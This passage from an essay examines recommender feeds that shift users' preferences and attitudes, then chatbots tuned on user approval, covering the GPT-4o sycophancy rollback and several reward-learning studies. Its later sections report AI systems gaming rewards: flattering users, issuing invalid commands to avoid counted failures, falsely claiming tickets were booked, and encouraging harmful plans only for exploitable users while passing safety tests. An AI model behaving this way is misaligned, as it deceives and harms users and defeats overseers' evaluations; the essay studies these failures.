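In practice, a company would have to rely on the predictive model, because it can't observe its users' preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged the recommenders with such a model, it correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon version above the unpenalised one. But it gave the unpenalised version a sum of 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. The model also relied on assumptions about how preferences lead to choices, which a company would find hard to check.

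The paper notes that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. But a news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, described the work as revealing that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", which is easy to mistake for a finding about systems that people use.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

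Luo and colleagues provide some evidence from real users. In 2022, a Chinese video platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, until each user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 of the others.

The reminders backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use remained about 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

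Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that those people liked them. The campaign forced it to show them one, and their response changed its later recommendations. After the boost ended, the feed kept moving towards categories popular with fans of celebrity content, such as games and anime, which supports this explanation. Viewing of live streams, which this ranking system doesn't control, didn't change.

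The explanation calls for some caution. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the results imply that a single clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached. Yet celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.06%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at picking videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

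If they are right, the system discovered a taste that people already had. Discovering a taste and creating one look much the same in the data, since engagement rises and stays up in both cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the feed changed what anyone wanted or made them more predictable. The platform's staff chose the reminders, so the algorithm didn't select them for their later benefits, as it would in Russell's account.

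It does show that a real recommender can turn a brief intervention into weeks of changed behaviour that nobody planned. A one-week A/B test would have measured the rise in use but not how long it lasted. A team that judged the campaign by engagement alone would have called it a success.

Evidence about what users think of such changes would help. The Social Science Research Council describes a study with Meta in which Facebook's ranking responds over time to feedback from users who agreed to take part.

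### Which changes are legitimate?

A platform can't simply ban influence. People take language courses and see therapists partly to change, and a music service that never altered anyone's taste would be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues point out in a later paper that the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe something good. Suppose an app persuades him to take up running, and he hates the first run but loves every run after that. The scores are the same as for the conspiracy theories, so an algorithm given only the scores can't tell the two cases apart.

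In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the moreish feed, a person's impulsive and reflective sides disagree at the same moment, and there is at least an argument for siding with the reflective one. That argument doesn't help if Bob is reflective and sincere both before and after his preferences change, as he may be. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count and find a serious weakness in each.

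| Objective | Preferences that judge each outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into old views |
| Natural-shift reward | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further |
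| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those the person could come to have | Often allows nothing but inaction |

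Several of these objectives have counterparts in ordinary product work. Recommenders that learn to maximise long-run engagement use real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A survey that asks people whether they are glad they spent the past year on an app is close to final reward, because they judge the whole year by what they want now. Such surveys are a sensible check on engagement, but a system that optimised their results could succeed by changing what people want so that they end up satisfied.

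Relying on people's original wishes can also harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

The weakness of natural-shift reward also applies to the 2022 method, which used a random feed as one of its benchmarks. People's views can change for the worse without a recommender, and a good recommender might have improved them. A random feed is also an odd stand-in for natural conditions, since people wouldn't normally watch randomly chosen videos.

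The most cautious option, unambiguous improvement, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person that the system could produce would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible state of the person's mind, and $EU_\theta$ is the value they would expect from the policy if they judged it in that state. This rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it also rules out the running app.

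Legitimacy may also depend on how a change comes about. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent preference changes that result from good arguments or evidence. Someone might be happy for a documentary to persuade them to stop eating meat, but object if a feed got them to stop by hiding every recipe that contained it, even though their later clicks could be identical. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't directly express a preference about how one is influenced, and they leave the question of legitimate influence open.

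A company could still use a weaker form of the cautious test. It could ask people when they join what they want from the service and what they want to avoid, then ask them a year later whether they are glad of how they use it. Changes that fit both answers are fairly safe. Where the answers conflict, as when someone now enjoys a habit they had hoped to avoid, the company has to use its own judgement, because its metrics can't settle the question. It should also put the same questions to people who have left, because those who remain are partly the ones whom the service has changed.

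## Are recommender systems a model of misaligned AI?

People often cite the social media feed as an example of misaligned AI that is already in use. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) compares aligning feeds with users and society to aligning AI with human values. If the comparison is sound, AI researchers can learn from systems that billions of people have used for years.

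The comparison with misaligned AI usually starts from the claim that feeds do harm. This claim combines three findings: feeds show people things that clash with their stated values, leave them less satisfied, and change their attitudes. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone might disagree with most of their feed but still enjoy it and keep the same attitudes.

### Clashing with stated values

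*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares what 715 American users of X said they valued with what X showed them in September and October 2024. The users completed a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, including humility and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that recorded both their feed of posts from accounts they followed and their "For You" feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects. The researchers scored the posts against the same 19 values.

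Posts from followed accounts generally reflected the user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them. The paper's explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), is that people often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns more from replies than from other responses. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions.

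A rare action can easily decide a ranking that adds up weighted predictions. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For an infuriating post, the chances are 1% and 2%. If a like is worth one point and a reply is worth $w$, the scores are

$$\text{agreeable} = 0.10 + 0.005w \qquad \text{infuriating} = 0.01 + 0.02w$$

The infuriating post ranks higher whenever $w$ is more than 6, although the user is less than a third as likely to respond to it.

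The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed that they did. Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had contributed most to "ragebait", and that the company had known angry replies were having this effect. In July 2026, X multiplied the weight of that prediction by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

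Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the researchers, stating that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. In an article republished by the South African website Stuff, three of the researchers wrote that people also engage with plenty of posts that reflect their values, mostly by liking them. The problem was therefore mainly how X weighted different kinds of engagement, which a company can correct without giving up engagement as its objective.

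The same article reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, although Epstein told 404 Media that a larger supply of right-wing posts might also contribute.

Platforms could rank posts by users' stated values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), by an overlapping team, describes controls that let people set a weight for each value, which 141 people tried in one experiment and 250 in another. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. But a feed that clashes with someone's values isn't necessarily bad. People who care about tradition may want to know what their opponents think, and Epstein worries that feeds built on values could become echo chambers.

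### Satisfaction

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) by asking users directly whether they wanted what the algorithm chose. In February 2023, the team collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated both sets of tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each tweet came from.

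| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets were clearly angrier, but users liked them slightly better overall and liked only the political ones less. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall and about 45% of the time in politics. The audit shows that engagement is a poor guide to what people want to read about politics, but it doesn't support the claim that the algorithm made the feed as a whole less satisfying.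 Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Twitter's algorithm barely beat a chronological feed of accounts that people had chosen to follow. This feed is a stronger baseline than the random recommendations that Ted Sanders compared with Netflix's.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on users' stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty the user had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

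A better measure of what users want would therefore do little for the people users enjoy seeing attacked. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without making the selection more one-sided. That variant adds a social goal to users' own preferences, so someone has to choose the goal. The test also drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. A platform could probably find civil posts from the other side that these users never had a chance to rate.

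### Attitudes

The largest early experiments on attitudes used Meta's platforms. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook users also saw less uncivil content. Users' political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change within the study period of up to three months. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises two related experiments that also did not change attitudes, one that reduced reshared posts and one that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources.

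Those results suggest that feed algorithms have little political effect, but turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, which they could do because X let people choose their feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

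Turning the algorithm on made people more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch changed party allegiance, hostility between parties or well-being.

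The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists and kept following them whichever feed they used. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. This could explain Meta's null results, because people who had used the algorithm for years would still follow the accounts it had led them to.

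The asymmetry could also reflect who was using the chronological feed before the experiment. These people had deliberately chosen it, so they may react differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they can't exclude differences they didn't measure. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

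Two other experiments changed the feed's contents rather than turning the algorithm on or off. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down some participants' X feeds and added more of them to others' feeds. 1,256 people completed the study.

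People who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each change equals about three years of the recent trend in American partisan hostility, but the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval for the warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test across Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, or that both parties' supporters would probably find valuable. Another added news from reliable sources. On average across the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings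 about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X.

| Experiment | People | Change to the feed | Length | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | Algorithm off | Up to 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 on X | Algorithm off for half | 7 weeks | None detected |
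| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 on X | Algorithm on for half | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | Fewer hostile posts for half | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on three platforms | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The alternative feeds improved people's attitudes by the researchers' standards, but those people reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. A company that judged these feeds by user surveys might have rejected them.

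Experiments on individuals may miss effects on the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed makes political debate less segregated even when nobody's attitudes change, because people spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. Experiments on individuals also don't show how publishers would adapt.

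These studies provide good evidence that engagement ranking can promote anger and depart from people's stated values, fairly good evidence that feeds can shift political attitudes a little, and weak evidence that ranking makes people less satisfied overall. None of them tests Russell's claim that algorithms change people to make them predictable. The conservative shift on X may not result from the pursuit of engagement, since Gauthier and colleagues think such effects depend on what a platform's owner wants. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

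### The case for the analogy

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued that work on recommenders would help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They listed five problems that the two fields share:

- **Resisting manipulation.** Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to exploit feeds and search engines, with more resources than any company's internal testers have.
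- **Understanding values from language.** People can express far more about what they want in words than in clicks.
- **Learning from limited human feedback.** Careful judgments are expensive, so both kinds of system must make good use of a few.
- **Communicating with people.** A system may need to explain its choices and ask what someone really wants.
- **Understanding human limits.** Methods that rely on human judgment have to allow for bias and inattention.

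They argued for studying these problems in recommenders mainly because research there could move faster. Researchers could try an idea on millions of people and discard it if it failed, whereas much alignment research at the time used toy environments. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI problem, but could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything.

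The argument about speed is limited because recommenders give fast feedback mainly on the measures that alignment researchers distrust. In field experiments, Stray, Baker and colleagues needed six months and thousands of volunteers to detect a 0.03 standard deviation reduction in polarisation, and years of work on Meta's platforms did not settle how algorithms affect attitudes.

Deployed recommenders involve real adversaries and real people's conflicting wishes, both of which are hard to simulate. Milli and colleagues could hardly have predicted from theory that a feed based on users' own ratings would keep hostility towards those users' opponents and drop other hostility. This finding is useful evidence for anyone who plans to align an AI system by asking people what they want.

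Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes a more theoretical case. She defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what an algorithm optimises, which is predictable behaviour, and the human goals that its predictions are supposed to serve. She attributes it to three mechanisms:

1. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so an algorithm trained on behaviour learns mostly about the reactions.
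2. The algorithm's choices influence what people do next, and their behaviour becomes its new training data. Small early differences can then grow.
3. Across millions of people, these loops produce effects that no individual prediction reveals, such as hostility between groups.

On this account, predicting behaviour better doesn't solve the problem. Lerman also doubts that publishing the algorithm would be enough, because people who understand how a feed provokes them can still be provoked. She concludes that some values require limits on optimisation, not just extra terms in the objective.

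404 Media's report on X supports the first mechanism, but it also suggests that a company may be able to close much of the gap by choosing better among the signals it already has, without measuring considered judgments or limiting optimisation. Likes are also quick reactions, but they mostly went to posts that people agreed with. Reducing the influence of replies from strangers apparently helped a great deal, even though X still ranked by predicted engagement.

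The second mechanism doesn't require AI. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which a website listed songs by unknown artists in order of previous downloads. Songs that got ahead early became more visible and attracted more downloads. A few came to dominate, but these varied widely between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality predicted its success poorly. If a simple sorted list can produce this failure, the failure is a warning about feedback in general, and we can learn little from it about advanced AI in particular.

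Lerman's third mechanism goes furthest beyond the evidence. She uses it to link political polarisation with poor mental health among teenagers, while acknowledging that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems. The experiments on ranking found little or no effect on polarisation and none on adults' well-being. They could have missed effects on whole societies or on children. But the framework explains almost any bad outcome on a platform equally well, so the fact that it fits a particular harm is weak evidence that the algorithm caused that harm.

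### Shah's objections

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed both the evidence of harm and the value for AI alignment. In comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Shah went through its four sources for the damage recommenders do. Two were news articles, which Shah considered close to worthless as evidence. A third described what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity, which could just as easily be caused by email. Shah was unsure whether recommenders had a major problem.

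This uncertainty matters because a change that fixes no identified problem may do harm. Shah imagined a company that trains a reward model on a few thousand of its users' considered judgments. The model then gives high scores to posts unlike any in its training data, such as ones that encourage people to commit suicide if they want to. In another case he imagined, the company lets people request content in their own words, and they ask for proof that their opponents are terrible.

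Shah's other objection was that recommenders lack what Shah saw as the core feature of AI alignment, a system that acts deliberately and makes new plans in unfamiliar situations. Shah therefore expected work on recommenders to contribute little, and thought that anyone whose real aim was to align AGI should work on that directly.

Vendrov wrote that he had come to agree with the criticism of the evidence over the previous year, and in October 2021 he added a note to the essay calling the evidence of concrete harm "quite weak and speculative". But he thought changes such as optimising for people's considered judgments would be valuable even if recommenders were doing no particular damage.

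He disputed the point about planning, replying that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning and can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. He added that they constantly encounter new situations because their environment keeps changing.

Shah replied, "How do you know that?" Most reinforcement learning systems Shah knew of were better understood as repeating what had worked before. The possible exceptions were the largest projects, such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go.

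Shah was right about the evidence of harm in 2021, but researchers have since done much better studies. These studies show that engagement ranking promoted anger on Twitter and that X's algorithm shifted some people's opinions. They have not found the severe damage that the original essay described, so Shah's doubts that there is a major problem remain reasonable.

The evidence on planning favours Shah. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned to provoke users first for a later gain, but only through repeated trials on the same few users. To support Vendrov's view, a recommender would have to work out an effective strategy in a situation quite unlike its training. A heavy weight on replies explains the ragebait on X without any strategy.

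The dispute also matters less than it did in 2021, when recommenders were among the few learning systems that affected many people's lives. Researchers can now study planning in AI agents instead.

### What feeds can and can't show about AI

Feeds are good evidence about what happens when a powerful process optimises a proxy for millions of people. The damage on X, an angrier feed, came from an ordinary choice of weights and didn't require anyone to intend it. The weights looked reasonable because a reply takes more effort than a like, so it is natural to treat it as a stronger sign of interest.

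Recommender systems also show that institutions can be slow to correct a fault that people already understand. Facebook's internal report on angry posts and replies became public in 2021. Milli and colleagues measured the amplification of anger on Twitter in early 2023, and the feeds that Epstein and colleagues recorded in late 2024 still had the problem. Bier says the change that made the biggest difference was an adjustment to one weight in July 2026. The fix was easy, and nothing in the software prevented it. The delay came from the company, which may have had commercial reasons to prefer an engaging feed.

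AI developers face similar pressures, so this history suggests that publishing evidence of a fault in their models, or even knowing its cause, wouldn't ensure a prompt repair. It is less useful for estimating how long a repair would take, because a developer whose model did something alarming would probably face more pressure to fix it than a company with an irritating feed.

Recommender systems don't help us predict whether an AI system would deceive the people who test it. A ranking model predicts what users will do, and nothing suggests that existing models can recognise a test or would benefit from behaving differently during one.

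Recommender systems are also uninformative about whether an AI would resist correction. When engineers change the weight given to replies, the ranking changes. Users, advertisers and managers may object, which can make a feed hard to change in practice. But an AI system that tried to preserve itself or its objective would be a different problem, and a company's reluctance to give up revenue is not evidence that such a system will exist.

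There is no good evidence that feeds acquire goals of their own. Bier reported a large improvement after X changed the weight its algorithm gives to replies. That change might have made little difference if the algorithm had learned to value conflict for its own sake, so the result fits a badly chosen objective much better. The absence of scheming in feeds is no reassurance about more capable AI, though, because nobody would expect a ranking model to scheme.

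### False confidence

Vendrov and Nixon themselves worried that success with recommenders could make AI more dangerous. If feeds became helpful and trustworthy, people might conclude that alignment was largely solved and hand more decisions to AI. The methods that worked for feeds might then fail on more capable systems, after public scepticism had faded. One commenter argued that a quick solution that works only for recommenders could also remove the incentive to develop one that would work for advanced AI, so it might be better to favour methods designed to scale.

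The public doesn't seem close to trusting feeds too much, but experts could make a narrower version of this mistake. Someone who has repaired many ranking systems may come to expect that a fault will show up in the data, that outsiders can measure it, and that changing a number will fix it. All of this was true of X's ragebait, but it would not be true of an AI system that behaved well whenever it detected a test.

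Success in aligning a feed could also mislead people. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a partly aligned recommender might suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane. The company would see calmer users and count this as progress. They also pointed out that a method for reducing anger can be used to increase it. Piccardi and colleagues did both with the same classifier, and the effects on people's feelings were similar in size.

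## Chatbots tuned on user approval

Training a feed's ranking model and deciding which changes to launch are separate jobs, but for a chatbot they can be nearly the same job. If a company trains its model on users' ratings and then launches the version that users rate highest in an A/B test, both steps select for approval. A likely result is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful.

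### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a model that can already write fluently and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as the weights on likes and replies shape a social media feed.

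The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval gets a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 1.3 to 1.25. But if memory makes the flattery more personal and raises its approval score to 1.05, the flattering answer wins by 1.325 to 1.3. That increase would make no difference if approval had no weight.

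The finished model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new version said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

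OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them down to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

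OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI rolled back to its late-March version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic as well, but going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

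### What went wrong

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But training optimised for the weighted sum of reward signals, in which the weight against sycophancy had become too small to matter, and the launch tests didn't check for it.

The proxy that failed was a user's opinion of an answer, which stood in for whether the answer had helped. It had been a good diagnostic, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. As a target, it suffered from causal Goodhart failure, because praising the user raises approval without making the answer more useful. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is probably only part of the explanation, because someone who believes a flattering answer may be just as pleased with it a month later.

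The A/B test couldn't reveal the problem because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Flattery can shift all of these in a model's favour, just as it can raise the reward.

The flattery was specification gaming. It arose because it scored well, and it defeated the purpose of the score. Specification gaming doesn't require a plan, and nothing in either account suggests the model had one. The company then selected for flattery again when it chose HH for its test results.

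OpenAI may have had a conflict of interest as well as a bad metric. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), OpenAI had trained earlier versions of GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. But daily use rose, in what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump, and engineers kept relying on the signals. OpenAI clearly didn't want a version as bad as HH, which it withdrew, but it did want the growth that came from the same method.

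### Would an ordinary experimenter have caught it?

A competent experimenter who knew nothing about alignment would have had some reasons to worry. Thumbs-up ratings are a short-term proxy, and teams that run feeds know that such proxies can reward clickbait. The experimenter might have run the test for longer or read users' comments as well as their average ratings. ChatGPT's most vocal users started complaining as soon as the update came out, so some of the people in the test may have disliked it too.

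But the usual safeguard would have failed. HH did well on daily returns, a measure much like Bing's sessions per user, so an experimenter who had learned from Bing's experience would have been reassured.

Alignment researchers gave a more specific warning. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A team that took this work seriously would have had a guardrail in place before it trained on thumbs-up ratings. This is a clearer success for alignment research than clickbait was, because the prediction came years before the product failure.

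OpenAI employed many people who understood the risk and had research under way on related problems, but none of this had become part of its launch process. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) judged that the biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is fair in hindsight, but a company that dropped every update that felt wrong to someone would drop many good ones. It could instead treat a vague objection as a reason to build a quick test. For example, OpenAI could have asked HH to assess the same business idea twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared the answers.

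### Training on hearts and code edits

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment Meta ran with real users of its Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict when people would respond to a message with a heart, known as a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), but different weights on Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

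| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the largest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one example it said "Bye!" over and over to a user typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval therefore doesn't necessarily teach a chatbot to keep people talking, and here it taught the models to do the opposite.

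Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues also calculated their uncertainty as if every prompt came from a different person, so the evidence for the middle version's result is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. Like the link between clicks and retention, this is a correlation across users, and it may only show that enthusiastic people do more of everything. The experiment did not show that training a model to get hearts keeps people coming back.

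Live feedback may be more trustworthy when users can check the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. The model learned to exploit two loopholes. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written.

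Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. It noticed the second because the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get things done. This seems right for code, which tends to break visibly, but people may never find out that the praise they received was unearned.

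### Finding the susceptible users

Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, simulated users tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, talked to a therapy chatbot. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded sensible advice.

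Even when only 2% of users could be gamed for approval, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the tuned model and the original.

This harm would also be hard to detect in an A/B test. Suppose the model makes 2% of users worse off by half a standard deviation on some measure of well-being. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and a standard test needs about 160,000 people in each group to detect that. Ratings would rise despite the harm, because the people harmed are the ones giving the thumbs-up. It would help to look separately at the users whose ratings or hours of use rise most.

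Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another AI judged harmful helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one case where it backfired, a chatbot whose booking tool always failed had learned to tell users that their tickets were booked. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

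The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues programmed some users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to find such people if they exist, but not how common they are. The gameable users' descriptions also usually hinted that they were gullible, which made the chatbot's task easier, although the result held without that hint.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

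In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied AI models competing for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose one message from each pair. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages and, in a second method, also on the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the resulting messages for falsehoods and other problems.

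The table gives the results of the second method on about 1,000 new products, candidates or stories. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
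| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
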